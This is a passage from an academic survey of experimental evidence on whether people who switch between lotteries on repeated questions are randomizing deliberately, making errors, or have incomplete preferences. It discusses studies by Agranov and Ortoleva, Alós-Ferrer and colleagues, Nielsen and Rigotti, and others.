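Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between lotteries with four equally likely payoffs, in tokens worth 5 cents each. They first answered ten questions four times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. In one of the four rounds, they could also pay one token for a computer to flip a coin between the two lotteries. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that each would appear three times. Only one round, drawn at random from both parts, counted for payment, and nobody saw any results until the end.

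In a hard question, neither lottery was obviously better. In an easy question, one lottery was much better without dominating the other. The remaining questions included a dominated lottery. The table shows the share of people who switched at least once on each kind of question and the share who paid for the coin at least once.

| Kind of question | Example, in tokens | Switched, distant repeats | Switched, in a row | Paid for the coin |
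|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 38, 38, 38 or 77 against 16, 16, 94 or 94 | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Easy | 85 for certain against 12, 14, 16 or 96 | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Dominated | 103 for certain against 98 for certain | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| All | | 90% | 71% | 29% |

On any one hard question, 39 to 51 per cent of people switched over the distant repeats and 33 to 48 per cent over the in-a-row repeats. Agranov and Ortoleva then sorted the 80 people by when they switched:

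- 49 people (61 per cent) switched in both formats but never on a dominated question. Agranov and Ortoleva attribute this pattern to deliberate randomization.
- 18 people (23 per cent) switched only on distant repeats, as errors or changing preferences would predict. Three of them also paid for the coin, which nobody with random expected utility would do.
- 5 people (6 per cent) never switched.
- 8 people fitted none of the models, because they switched on a dominated question or only when the repeats came in a row.

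This classification depends on an assumption about how long randomness lasts. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person with changing preferences keeps the same utility function for all three consecutive repeats, and that a person who makes errors gathers no new evidence after the first answer. They acknowledge that their test is not decisive without this assumption, because a model with a fresh random term for each answer also produces switching between consecutive repeats. A modest error rate could account for the switching on hard questions, which averaged 41 per cent. If everyone picked their less favoured lottery 17 per cent of the time, independently at each repeat, about 42 per cent of people would switch at least once in three answers.

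Response times give the assumption some support. When hard questions were repeated in a row, people took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the others. They were just as quick on repeats of the dominated question, where they only had to move the mouse. On distant repeats of the hard questions, the medians were 10, 7 and 6 seconds. People seem to have made a plan at the first in-a-row question and then carried it out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people also speed up because they have already read the lotteries, and that a quick decision can still be noisy.

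At the end of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked people why they had given different answers to consecutive repeats of the same question. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies, and agreed on how to classify 52 of the people who had switched. Of these, 41 (79 per cent) said that they had switched on purpose, 6 said that they had changed their minds, and nobody called it a mistake. About 70 per cent of those who said they had switched on purpose mentioned hedging, diversifying or the different risks of the two lotteries. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Varying answers has no such advantage in average winnings when only one answer counts, but the switching may still have been deliberate. People also make up reasons after the fact, and participants were not rewarded for answering this question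 accurately.

To find out whether people switched because the stakes were low, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology one of the hard questions three times in a row, with tokens worth ten times as much. One of the lotteries now offered an even chance of $45. Half the students switched, compared with 45 per cent on the same question in the main experiment. In two similar experiments that repeated other kinds of question in a row, 34 per cent of 47 students switched between payments at different dates, and 42 per cent of 57 switched between ways of dividing money among three people.

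### Applications, coins and chosen mixtures

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews other ways of testing whether people want to randomize. The best-known field evidence comes from Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, who studied university applications in Germany. Applicants submitted several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one, drawn at random, counted. They had no strategic reason to vary their rankings, but 14 per cent submitted rankings that contradicted each other.

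Dwenger and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments. In one, people made the same choice twice, knowing that one answer would count, and 28 per cent switched. In another, 53 per cent let a free coin flip decide for them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see the difference as evidence against a link between wanting to randomize and answering inconsistently, but the difference alone does not count against a link. If 53 per cent of people want a fair coin flip and toss a separate mental coin for each of two answers, only half of them will switch, or about 27 per cent of everyone. The close match with 28 per cent may be luck, since the figures come from separate experiments.

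Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck let people choose almost any mixture of two lotteries, rather than the single mixture a coin offers, and had them check their choice. About 95 per cent of participants chose a mixture at least once, and roughly 45 per cent of all choices were mixtures. The researchers also asked some of the same questions several times in a row. For two pairs of lotteries, the correlations between the mixture people chose and their repeated answers were 0.33 and 0.42. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that people who chose one lottery outright in both tasks account for most of this relationship. The correlations therefore provide little evidence that people who want a mixture try to produce it through repeated answers.

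In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva offered people a list of choices between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and let them set the probability of getting each option. More than three-quarters of people wanted to randomize over a range of sure amounts, on average from $5.30 to $12. That range is much too wide for exact indifference, and it extends above $10, the lottery's expected value, where a risk-averse person should take the sure amount. People may randomize in this range because they like mixtures, or because they are unsure which option they prefer. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that the data also fit the second explanation.

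People's willingness to randomize depends on what the choice is about and how the experimenter describes it. In the fairness experiment by Philipp Kircher and colleagues, about a third of people chose a lottery, but only 6 per cent did when both options were goods for themselves. When Yudistira Permana offered people a random draw labelled "I am not sure what to choose", they took it less than 10 per cent of the time. In a field experiment, Xing Zhang and Songfa Zhong found that people donated 20 per cent more when they could flip a coin to decide which charity received the money.

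### The same people mix in different tasks

If randomizing comes from a stable preference, the people who mix in one task should also mix in others. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, gave 84 students four kinds of task:

- choosing between two bets, one of which dominated the other
- choosing between a risky bet and a sure $15
- playing a game against past players, knowing how often they had made each move
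- playing games against other people in the room.

Each question appeared 20 times on a single screen, and only one of the 20 answers could count. A person was classed as mixing on a question if they gave their most frequent answer fewer than 18 times. By this standard, 52 per cent of people mixed in all four kinds of task and 17 per cent mixed in none.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that people with noisier judgement would also appear to mix in every task. They add that people mixed less when one option became clearly better, as we would expect if noise caused the mixing. But noise is not a very natural explanation when 20 copies of a question are on the same screen, because a person would have to judge the same two bets afresh many times with both bets and all their other answers in view.

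Both sides have trouble explaining the results for dominated bets. In one question, the better bet paid $25 with probability 0.8 and otherwise $5, and the worse bet had the probabilities reversed. People who mixed took the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average. When its chance of winning was 0.55, they took it 11.6 times. These averages are close to the 16 and 11 expected if people chose each bet as often as it wins, which psychologists call probability matching. In the 0.8 question, mixing cost these people about $2.70 on average. Someone who randomizes to get better final odds, as in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, would never choose the worse bet.

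Agranov and colleagues tested whether people were mixing because they mistakenly thought a losing number was "due" to win and switched bets to catch it. In a second experiment with 84 new students, a single draw settled all 20 answers, so there was no sequence of results to predict. People mixed about as much as before: 45 per cent mixed in every kind of task and 13 per cent in none.

In a third experiment, 93 students answered the 20 copies of each question one at a time and learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. This made it easier to treat each answer as a separate choice. About 40 per cent of them mixed on the dominated bets, more than 20 percentage points fewer than in the first experiment, and the share stayed there when the same people then answered all 20 copies on one screen. Mixing between a risky bet and a sure amount did not fall. So some people who mix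 on purpose stop once they consider their answers one by one, and apparently they never preferred the mixture. In an online version, people mixed just as much when the instructions strongly suggested that the researchers did not want them to, so they were unlikely to be mixing to please the experimenter.

### Hard questions and close questions

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mainly criticize the comparison between hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva found that the label "hard" still predicted switching strongly after they controlled for the difference in expected utility between the lotteries, and concluded that near-indifference could not explain the switching. But they had chosen the questions from a pilot experiment, labelling a question hard if people answered it slowly and split about evenly. People also answer slowly and split about evenly when two options are close in value,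 so the procedure selected close pairs as the hard ones.

In the hard questions, the expected values of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens, or 36 cents. In the easy questions, they differed by 15 to 60 tokens. Because no question fell between the two groups, a regression can hardly separate the effect of a small difference from the effect of the hard or easy label.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues filled this gap in their first experiment, which produced the 18.8 per cent inconsistency rate reported earlier. They used 37 pairs, made up of the seven that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row and 30 new ones, and spaced out the repeats of every pair. They estimated each person's utility function from 20 separate questions. People were inconsistent on 50 per cent of the hard questions, 16 per cent of the new ones and 1.5 per cent of the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, consistency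 rose with the average utility gap (a correlation of 0.71). When the researchers analysed only the seven original pairs and controlled for whether a pair was hard, the estimated effect of the utility gap fell by more than half.

How close the two options are therefore affects how often people switch when a question is repeated much later, and the original experiment could not have measured this effect well. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that questions where one option dominates the other are an exception. People almost never switch on these questions, even when the payoffs differ by only half a token on average.

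Their criticism removes one argument for deliberate randomization, but it does not show that people switch by mistake. Under the entropy model described earlier, a person who likes to mix also mixes more when the options are close, because they lose less by mixing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same pattern in the second part of the experiment, when people openly chose mixtures. The correlation between the utility gap and how firmly people chose one lottery was 0.66 across the 37 pairs, nearly as high as for repeated answers.

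### Do repeated answers match the chosen mixture?

In that second part, people saw each pair of lotteries once more and chose one of five urns. Each urn held four balls marked A or B, with the number of As ranging from zero to four across the urns, and a ball drawn from the chosen urn decided which lottery the person got. Someone who had answered a question four times could therefore openly choose the same mix of A and B as in their earlier answers.

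People chose a mixture in 945 of 3,811 cases (25 per cent). Their earlier answers matched the proportions of that mixture in only 144 of these (15 per cent). Because matches were much rarer than mismatches, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that people answer inconsistently to produce the mixture they want.

A low match rate is less damaging than it looks, because even someone who randomized exactly as intended would often miss the target. Suppose a person wants lottery A three-quarters of the time and makes an independent mental draw for each of four answers. The chance of choosing A exactly three times is

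4 × (¾)³ × ¼ ≈ 42 per cent.

A person who wants an even mixture has a 6/16, or 37.5 per cent, chance of choosing each lottery twice in four independent draws. The 945 cases included 608 mixtures of three balls to one and 337 even mixtures, so independent draws would match the mixture in 40.5 per cent of cases overall. This figure, rather than 100 per cent, is the right benchmark for the observed rate.

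| How people might answer | Exact match with the chosen mixture | Same lottery all four times |
|---|---|---|
| Split the four answers as planned | 100% | 0% |
| Make a separate mental draw each time | 41% | 25% |
| Make one draw and repeat it | 0% | 100% |
| What people did | 15% | 61% |

The shortfall is still large. If the 945 sets of repeated answers were shuffled at random among the 945 chosen mixtures, about 14 per cent would match, so the real answers match barely more often than chance. People also stuck to one lottery far more often than independent draws would produce. They could have made a single mental draw and repeated it, which would explain the many identical answers, but they would have had to recognize each question and remember their draw while answering many others.

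The mixtures people chose were somewhat related to their earlier answers. People who gave lottery A one ball in four had chosen it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who gave it two balls and 88 per cent for those who gave it three. People had also been inconsistent in 39 per cent of cases where they later chose a mixture, compared with 12 per cent of cases where they did not. A weak wish to mix could produce this pattern, but so could near-indifference, which makes both errors and open mixing more likely.

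In 352 of the experiment's 716 cases of inconsistent answers, the person later chose one lottery outright when they could have had any of three mixtures for free. Unless their preferences had changed by then, these people were not trying to get a mixture when they switched answers. These cases may therefore be more informative than those in which the person chose a mixture.

The experiment provides less evidence on in-a-row repeats, because all its repeats were far apart and unannounced. To test Agranov and Ortoleva's main result more closely, researchers would ask people for a mixture and then announce the repeats, as Feldman and Rehbeck did, but with enough people choosing real mixtures to show whether the proportions match those in their repeated choices.

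### Halved payoffs and a more expensive coin

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues next tried to change how often people randomize on purpose. They offered 225 online participants the same 37 pairs of lotteries twice, once with full payoffs and once with a 50 per cent tax on every payoff. Participants could choose either lottery or a free coin flip between them. Halving the payoffs brings the lotteries closer in value under most plausible utility functions, so the researchers predicted more coin flips. The share of coin flips rose from 4.7 per cent to 5.5 per cent with the tax, a small but statistically significant increase.

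This confirms that closeness affects deliberate mixing, but it does little to distinguish between the rival explanations. A person with an entropy bonus would also mix more, because the tax halves the utility gap and leaves the bonus unchanged. Under the cautious model, if all of the person's utility functions show constant relative risk aversion, the tax halves every certainty equivalent and the best mixture stays the same. Lower stakes may also make people less willing to think, so they flip a coin instead.

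In the third experiment, 221 online participants answered Agranov and Ortoleva's seven questions eight times each, with the repeats spaced apart. In four of the rounds they could also choose a coin flip, which cost nothing, 10p, 30p or 50p. They chose the free coin 11.9 per cent of the time and one they had to pay for 4.5 per cent of the time, but in the rounds without a coin they gave inconsistent answers in 32 per cent of cases.

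Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count occasions and conclude that deliberate randomization is infrequent, while Agranov and Ortoleva count people and emphasize that a sizable minority will pay for it. Their data are closer than these descriptions suggest. In the new experiment, 56 of the 221 participants (25 per cent) paid for a coin at least once, compared with 29 per cent of the Los Angeles students.

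Some coin flips in the online experiment do not reflect a wish for a mixture. Participants chose to flip a coin 5.2 per cent of the time on the dominated pair, where doing so could only make them worse off, compared with 7.0 per cent on hard pairs. Carelessness may account for many of these choices. The utility gap also did not significantly predict who chose the coin, but with only seven pairs, the experiment had little power to detect such a relationship.

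The participants' explanations were quite different from those in Los Angeles. About 90 per cent had noticed that some questions were repeated, and 84 per cent of these said they had tried to answer consistently. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 described hedging or something similar. Even if all 31 had been inconsistent on every pair, they could account for only 217 of the 499 inconsistent cases. The students in Los Angeles were explaining their answers to repeats they had been told about, so both sets of explanations could be accurate.

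### New lotteries and mouse movements

Manghi and colleagues repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 109 students in Rome and new lotteries. When the repeats of a question were far apart, people were inconsistent in 34 per cent of easy cases and 38 per cent of hard ones. When the repeats came in a row, the rates were 20 and 27 per cent. The easy questions were clearly not as easy as the original ones, and in one of them both lotteries had the same expected value.

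Manghi and colleagues argue that people switch when a lottery's attractive features conflict, for instance when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize is also more likely to pay nothing. They interpret the switching as a strategy of occasionally trying for the top prize, and say that closeness in expected value does not matter. Their first regression supports this, with an effect near zero. But in two later regressions, which include a measure of conflict between features, people switch significantly more when the expected values are closer. Their formal model gives each feature a weight and adds up the advantages of each lottery. It also makes switching most likely when the totals are nearly equal, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would call a weak preference.

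Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tracked the mouse movements of 49 students in another version of the experiment. The students clicked a button at the bottom of the screen to reveal two lotteries, then moved the mouse to one of the top corners to choose. Someone drawn to both options tends to take a curved path, so the researchers measured the area between each path and a straight line to the chosen lottery. When the same question was repeated far apart, 84 per cent of the students switched lotteries, and 65 per cent did so when it was repeated in a row.

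When the repeats were far apart, the paths were just as curved on later answers as on the first, but when the repeats came in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first answer. This could be because people make a plan at the start and then carry it out, but it could also be because they grow familiar with the question. The response times are ambiguous in the same way.

Adamo and Coricelli draw a bolder conclusion from the distant repeats. They set aside 12 students who switched on dominated questions and whose paths looked erratic when they switched. The other 37 students' paths were no more curved when they switched than when they repeated their first answer. Adamo and Coricelli expect errors to come with more hesitation, so they take this as evidence that these students were deliberately balancing their answers over time. But errors involve no extra hesitation in a drift-diffusion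 model with fixed thresholds, so an error model of that kind might also produce equally curved paths. The researchers also compared two very simple models, one with noisy expected utility and one with coin flips near indifference. The noisy model fitted better, but they consider the comparison inconclusive.

Across the three versions of the experiment, switching in one format probably predicts switching in the other, but only weakly. On hard questions, Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who switched in a row were 14 percentage points more likely to have switched over distant repeats. Manghi and colleagues also found a 14-point difference when they used switching over distant repeats to predict switching in a row. Adamo and Coricelli report no significant relationship, but their estimate of 5 points has a standard error of 8, so it is compatible with the other two. A wish to mix in both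 formats could explain the relationship, but so could some people being closer to indifference or more error-prone than others.

### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney compared deliberate randomization with noise using the experiment from the previous section, in which people were later offered their own mixtures as options. In the main version, 300 online participants set the proportions with a slider, and about half of their answers were real mixtures. When a mixture came back as an option, participants could use the slider again to combine it with the original lottery.

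People kept their mixture in fewer than 15 per cent of cases, even though Adeney counted any weight of 90 per cent or more as keeping it. Participants moving the slider at random would have met this standard 18.2 per cent of the time. If the slider shows which lottery people lean towards rather than a mixture they want, they should lean the same way both times. For example, someone who first gave lottery A 70 per cent should now give A more than half the weight against the mixture. People leaned the same way in 75.7 per cent of cases.

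Adeney concludes that mixtures mostly reflect noisy choice, but the second standard is much easier to meet. Random second answers would meet it 59.6 or 68.5 per cent of the time, depending on how the benchmark treats the first answers. Noisy choice beats the stricter benchmark by only about 7 percentage points.

The test also cannot distinguish noise from a liking for mixing itself. The person with an entropy bonus chooses x 70 per cent of the time when its utility is 0.85 higher than that of y. The 70/30 mixture contains y only 30 per cent of the time, so x is better than the mixture by only 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25. Given a choice between x and the mixture, this person therefore chooses x 56 per cent of the time. Under Adeney's test, this would count as noisy choice, although the person mixed on purpose both times. The results are therefore evidence against theories in which people mix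 to get the best final odds, but have little bearing on other reasons for mixing.

### Facts and definitions

The two sides hold similar views on questions repeated in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the switching in these experiments convincing evidence of a preference for randomization when the option is explicit and salient, although they warn that announcing the repeats may suggest to people that the experimenter wants varied answers. They also accept that some people's inconsistency is partly deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva write in their review that errors and changing preferences cause some random choice, and that the wish to randomize is an additional cause.

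Researchers still disagree about how much of the switching between distant repeats of a question comes from a wish to randomize. The urn experiment suggests that it is at most about half, if people's later choices show what they wanted earlier. Neither response times nor mouse movements have settled whether people make fresh errors when asked the same question three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva's classification relies on the assumption that they don't.

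Other disagreements are about what "deliberate" means. Agranov and Ortoleva use a questionnaire to ask people whether they meant to vary their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require the answers to match a mixture that the person would choose openly, and Adeney requires the person to still prefer that mixture when it is offered as a single lottery. A student who takes the worse bet one time in five because it wins one time in five passes Agranov and Ortoleva's test but could easily fail Adeney's.

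Suppose someone struggles to choose between two nearly equal lotteries, gets tired and flips a coin. Agranov and Ortoleva can say that this person wanted to randomize. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can say that the cause was a weak preference, and that a deliberate decision may have causes that the person is not aware of. Both descriptions can be true of the same coin flip, so more data on switching will not resolve cases like this one.

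## Indecision and incomplete preferences

Someone may flip a coin between two lotteries because they cannot say which is better, even if the two are not close in value. Economists say such people have incomplete preferences. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in 1962. He thought it was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

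### Utility functions that disagree

In Aumann's theory, a person has a set U of utility functions instead of one. The person likes lottery x at least as much as lottery y if and only if

expected u(x) ≥ expected u(y) for every u in U.

If some of the functions favour x and others favour y, the person has no ranking of the two.

Suppose the set contains the two functions used earlier, the square root of money and money itself. An even chance of €20 (R) is worth a certain €5 under the first and a certain €10 under the second. This person prefers R to any sure amount below €5, and prefers any sure amount above €10 to R. Between €5 and €10, the sure amount is better under the first function and R is better under the second, so the person can't rank R against a certain €8 (S). They would never choose the dominated lottery R over R+, because R+ has higher expected utility under both functions.

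In Truman Bewley's version, a person has one utility function but several beliefs. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings must choose between €8 and a bet that pays €20 if it rains tomorrow. The bet is better if the chance of rain is above 40 per cent. If they consider any figure between 30 and 60 per cent reasonable, they can't rank the two.

When a person cannot rank two lotteries but the experimenter insists on an answer, something other than preference has to decide it, such as a coin flip, a passing impulse or the position of the lotteries on the screen. The deciding factor may differ the next time, so the person's answers can vary even though their utility functions have not changed. Neither answer is an error, because neither lottery was better according to the person's preferences.

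Someone with random preferences would follow one of these functions at a time, and someone who fits the cautious model would value R at €5 and always take S. A person with incomplete preferences has no rule for choosing when the functions rank the options differently.

### The small-improvement test

Someone who is indifferent between two options also has no reason to pick one over the other, but anything better than one must then be better than the other. Someone indifferent between S and R should therefore stop switching if the sure amount rises from €8 to €9. The person with two utility functions can keep switching, because €9 is still between €5 and €10.

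The table gives the probability of choosing the sure amount or, in the last column, the larger amount. For changing preferences, the sure amount the person considers as good as R is equally likely to be anywhere between €5 and €10. The Fechner row uses logit errors with β = 1 and constant relative risk aversion with ω ≈ 0.24, which makes S and R equally good.

| Explanation | €8 or R | €9 or R | €11 or R | €9 or €8 |
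|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between €8 and R | Anything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Incomplete preferences | Anything | Anything | 100% | 100% |
| Changing preferences | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Fechner errors | 50% | 64% | 85% | 64% |

If a person still switches when the sure amount is raised to €9, they were not simply indifferent at €8. But this doesn't distinguish incompleteness from noise, since if choices were subject to error, the extra euro would reduce the switching rate only from 50 to 46 per cent. As with dominated lotteries, always choosing €9 over €8 is evidence only against a Fechner model with the same noise for every pair.

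Even the conclusion about indifference assumes that people notice the improvement. Smith points out in *The random thickness of indifference* that indifference can be "thick" in some models, meaning that people remain indifferent after a small improvement. This is a serious concern when people compare sounds or line lengths, but less so when they compare €8 and €9.

### Which patterns of choice fit indecision

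Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, work out which choice probabilities could come from each of three sources:

- Indifference: the person has a complete ranking and sometimes chooses each of the best options on a menu, but never any other.
- Indecision: the ranking may have gaps, and the person sometimes chooses each option that nothing else on the menu beats, but never any other.
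- Experimentation: the person has a complete ranking and chooses the best options most often, but occasionally tries inferior ones, with worse options never tried more often than better ones.

Under both indifference and indecision, a person who sometimes picks an option from a large menu also sometimes picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. A second condition differs between the two. Suppose a person sometimes picks x over y when only those two are available, and sometimes picks y from a larger menu that includes x. Under indifference, they must sometimes pick x from the larger menu too. Under indecision, they must do so only if they also sometimes pick x in a two-option choice against each option they sometimes pick from that menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices fit either explanation exactly when they meet the shared condition and that explanation's version of the second.

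| Pattern of choice | Indifference | Indecision | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y split evenly; both always beat z | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| x splits evenly with y and with z; y always beats z; x and y split evenly when all three are available | No | Fits | No |
| From any menu, the best option 90% of the time and the second best 10% | No | No | Fits |
| x splits evenly with y and with z; y beats z 60% of the time; all are sometimes chosen from the full menu, y more often than z | Fits | Fits | No |

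The second row is the small-improvement test, with R as x, €9 as y and €8 as z. The last row shows that the tests for indifference and indecision are weak. They check only whether a probability is zero, so any data in which every option has some chance of being chosen will pass. The Boltzmann rule therefore fits all three sources. The method treats all the options as equally good if the rule's probabilities come from indifference or indecision, but ranks them by utility if the probabilities come from experimentation. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient evidence.

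They also prove that additive random utility with bounded errors always fits indecision. For example, if three options have utilities 1, 2 and 3, each with an error of +0.7 or −0.7, the middle option sometimes loses to the worst and sometimes beats the best. The worst never beats the best, because their utilities differ by 2 and errors can close a gap of at most 1.4. The person seems unable to compare the middle option with either of the others, but they have a complete ranking and sometimes misjudge it.

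Offering a compromise can distinguish changing preferences from indecision. Someone with two moods might rank y first and z last in one, z first and y last in the other, and the compromise x second in both. They would sometimes choose x over y and sometimes x over z, but never choose x when all three are available. An undecided person should sometimes choose x from all three, because neither y nor z is clearly better. This test works as long as the person with changing preferences has no third mood in which x comes first.

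### Postponing a choice or declining to make one

Because choices alone reveal so little, experimenters have given people other ways to respond. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small cost to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) reply that this conclusion assumes a link between indecision and a wish to keep options open. A person with complete preferences might also postpone a choice because their tastes could change before the next session.

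Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could defer a choice with people who had to choose. Those who had to choose were less consistent, as we would expect if some of their answers reflected no preference. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that results from experiments with deferral could also reflect unstable preferences, a wish to randomize or the effort of working out what one wants.

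Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say "I don't know" rather than defer a choice. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They compared each of 25 gambles with one that paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and each of the same 25 with one that paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. They could rank either gamble higher, rank both the same or say that they did not know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers and paid according to what the estimate implied about a question the person had never faced. The researchers left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so people had a reason to give one when unsure.

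39 per cent of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between this answer and indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. In a separate experiment with 200 people, where some payoffs were hidden or written as complicated formulas, 76 per cent said "don't know" at least once.

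The gambles that people could not rank against the $9 and $11 gamble were also less similar to it than the gambles they ranked the same. With each gamble's two dollar payoffs plotted as coordinates, the average distance from the $9 and $11 gamble was 6.3 for those they could not rank and 4.7 for those they ranked the same. So people had trouble comparing very different gambles, not only gambles of nearly equal value.

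Participants also answered all the questions without the last two responses, and contradicted 14 per cent of the strict rankings they gave with those responses available. Almost all participants (95 per cent) had at least one such reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of the reversals come from incompleteness that people are unaware of. But 14 per cent is a normal rate of inconsistency, and if everyone independently reversed each of about 45 strict rankings with that probability, almost everyone would have at least one reversal. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people said they could not answer, which is better evidence of incompleteness. However, a question that is hard to judge could also lead some people to reverse their ranking and others to say they cannot answer.

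When people had to choose, their choices more often formed cycles, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Incompleteness and indifference explained about a third of these cycles. The usual theories of incomplete preferences do not allow strict preferences to be circular. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incompleteness and circular preferences in its data, and notes that nobody has tested a theory that allows both.

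### Ranges of indecision

Other experiments apply the small-improvement test repeatedly, by making one option slightly better in each successive row of a list. An indifferent person should be unsure in one row at most. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer used such lists in 2015 to measure the range over which people's preferences were imprecise. Halevy and colleagues note that these answers did not affect what participants earned.

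In an experiment with real payments, Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between two urns of 100 red and black balls in each of 21 rows. People could win €15 if their colour came up. One urn had an unknown mix of colours, while the other went from all red to all black across the rows, in steps of five balls. People could instead say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then chose for them. About half did so in more than one row. Hardly anyone did when the choice was between a known urn and a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

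A taste for mixtures could also produce these answers. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this with a second experiment, using people's willingness to pay for the mixture. Someone who mixes in several rows because they prefer the mixture should pay a little for it, whereas an undecided person may see no reason to pay. Of the people who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and a third as if they liked to randomize, while the rest fitted both descriptions.

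Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, interpret payment in the opposite way. In their experiment with 192 people, one player proposed how to divide €20, and the other, the receiver, could accept or reject the offer. If the receiver rejected it, neither got anything. When the offer is €3, the wish for money conflicts with the wish for fair treatment. Receivers could also set a probability of accepting. Of the receivers, 86.5 per cent used a probability strictly between zero and one for at least two offers, and 66 per cent of those who randomized were willing to pay to do so.

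Ong and Qiu take paying as a sign of indecision because they assume undecided people are cautious and use the mixture to hedge between their conflicting wishes. Paying rules out indifference. But a person who settles every conflict by the same cautious rule acts exactly like someone with complete preferences who likes to hedge, so the experiment can't show whether the underlying preferences are incomplete.

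### Mixtures that no complete ranking explains

Halevy and colleagues looked for answers that complete preferences could not explain, even if those preferences favored hedging. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered a bet on the left shape being larger and a bet on the right one, each with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, students stated what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet. They could instead give a range of chances, and if the lottery's chance fell within it, they would get the bet or the lottery with equal probability. They could also choose either bet or a mixture of the two.

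Suppose a student names a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets.

1. At the top of the range, the student is willing to mix the left bet equally with a 55 per cent lottery rather than take the lottery alone.
2. The same is true of the right bet.
3. A person who likes hedging should then also accept an even mixture of those two mixtures. It consists of one quarter left bet, one quarter right bet and one half lottery.
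4. Exactly one of the bets wins, so this combination wins with probability ¼ + ½ × 0.55, or 52.5 per cent.

The student would be accepting a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize instead of a 55 per cent chance. Nobody with complete preferences who likes hedging and wants to win would do this.

Students named at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds, and in 43 per cent of those rounds their answers contradicted every preference of this kind. They mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of all rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of this mixing to indifference, 38 per cent to hedging and 30 per cent to incomplete preferences. They reached the 30 per cent by elimination, so it could include mistakes, although students who did well on a quiz about the rules gave only slightly fewer contradictory answers. Adeney estimates that incomplete preferences explain a much smaller share of mixing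 between lotteries.

The ranges are hard to explain as the result of a bonus that students get from mixing. A student who names exactly 60 per cent for a bet would rather have the bet outright than mix it with a 59 per cent lottery, so the bonus is worth very little to this student. Yet many students gave single figures in some rounds and wide ranges in others. Excluding single figures, the ranges averaged about 27 percentage points.

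The clearest evidence that indecision differs from ordinary difficulty comes from two pairs of shapes, one of squares and one of rectangles, with almost the same areas. Students bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles. But they named exactly 50 per cent for both bets in half of the square rounds and only 18 per cent of the rectangle rounds, and they gave at least one range in 32 per cent of the square rounds and 54 per cent of the rectangle rounds. An analyst who saw only how often they picked correctly would conclude that the two comparisons were equally noisy.

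### Undecided, or unsure of one's own ranking?

People who say they don't know what they prefer may have a complete ranking that they have not yet discovered. In Nielsen and Rigotti's survey, 75 per cent of those who had said "don't know" explained that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and 17 per cent said they did not know how to compare the gambles. The first answer is at least as consistent with an undiscovered ranking as with an incomplete one.

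However, uncertainty about one's tastes is not enough to explain the ranges. Suppose someone thinks their true utility function is either the square root of money or money itself, gives each some probability and maximizes the average. That average is itself a utility function, so exactly one sure amount between €5 and €10 is as good as R, and an extra euro would end the indecision. To stay undecided over a range, the person must also be cautious, judge with error or be unable to assign probabilities to the two functions.

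Nielsen and Rigotti tested directly whether uncertainty about the facts explains indecision. About half of their participants were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43 per cent said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of the others. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still did so. For these gambles, the indecision came mostly from attitudes to risk, but the result does not show whether participants had a definite attitude that they could have discovered. In the experiment with shapes, everyone wanted the same prize, so uncertainty about tastes could not explain the ranges, though students might have been unsure of their own beliefs.

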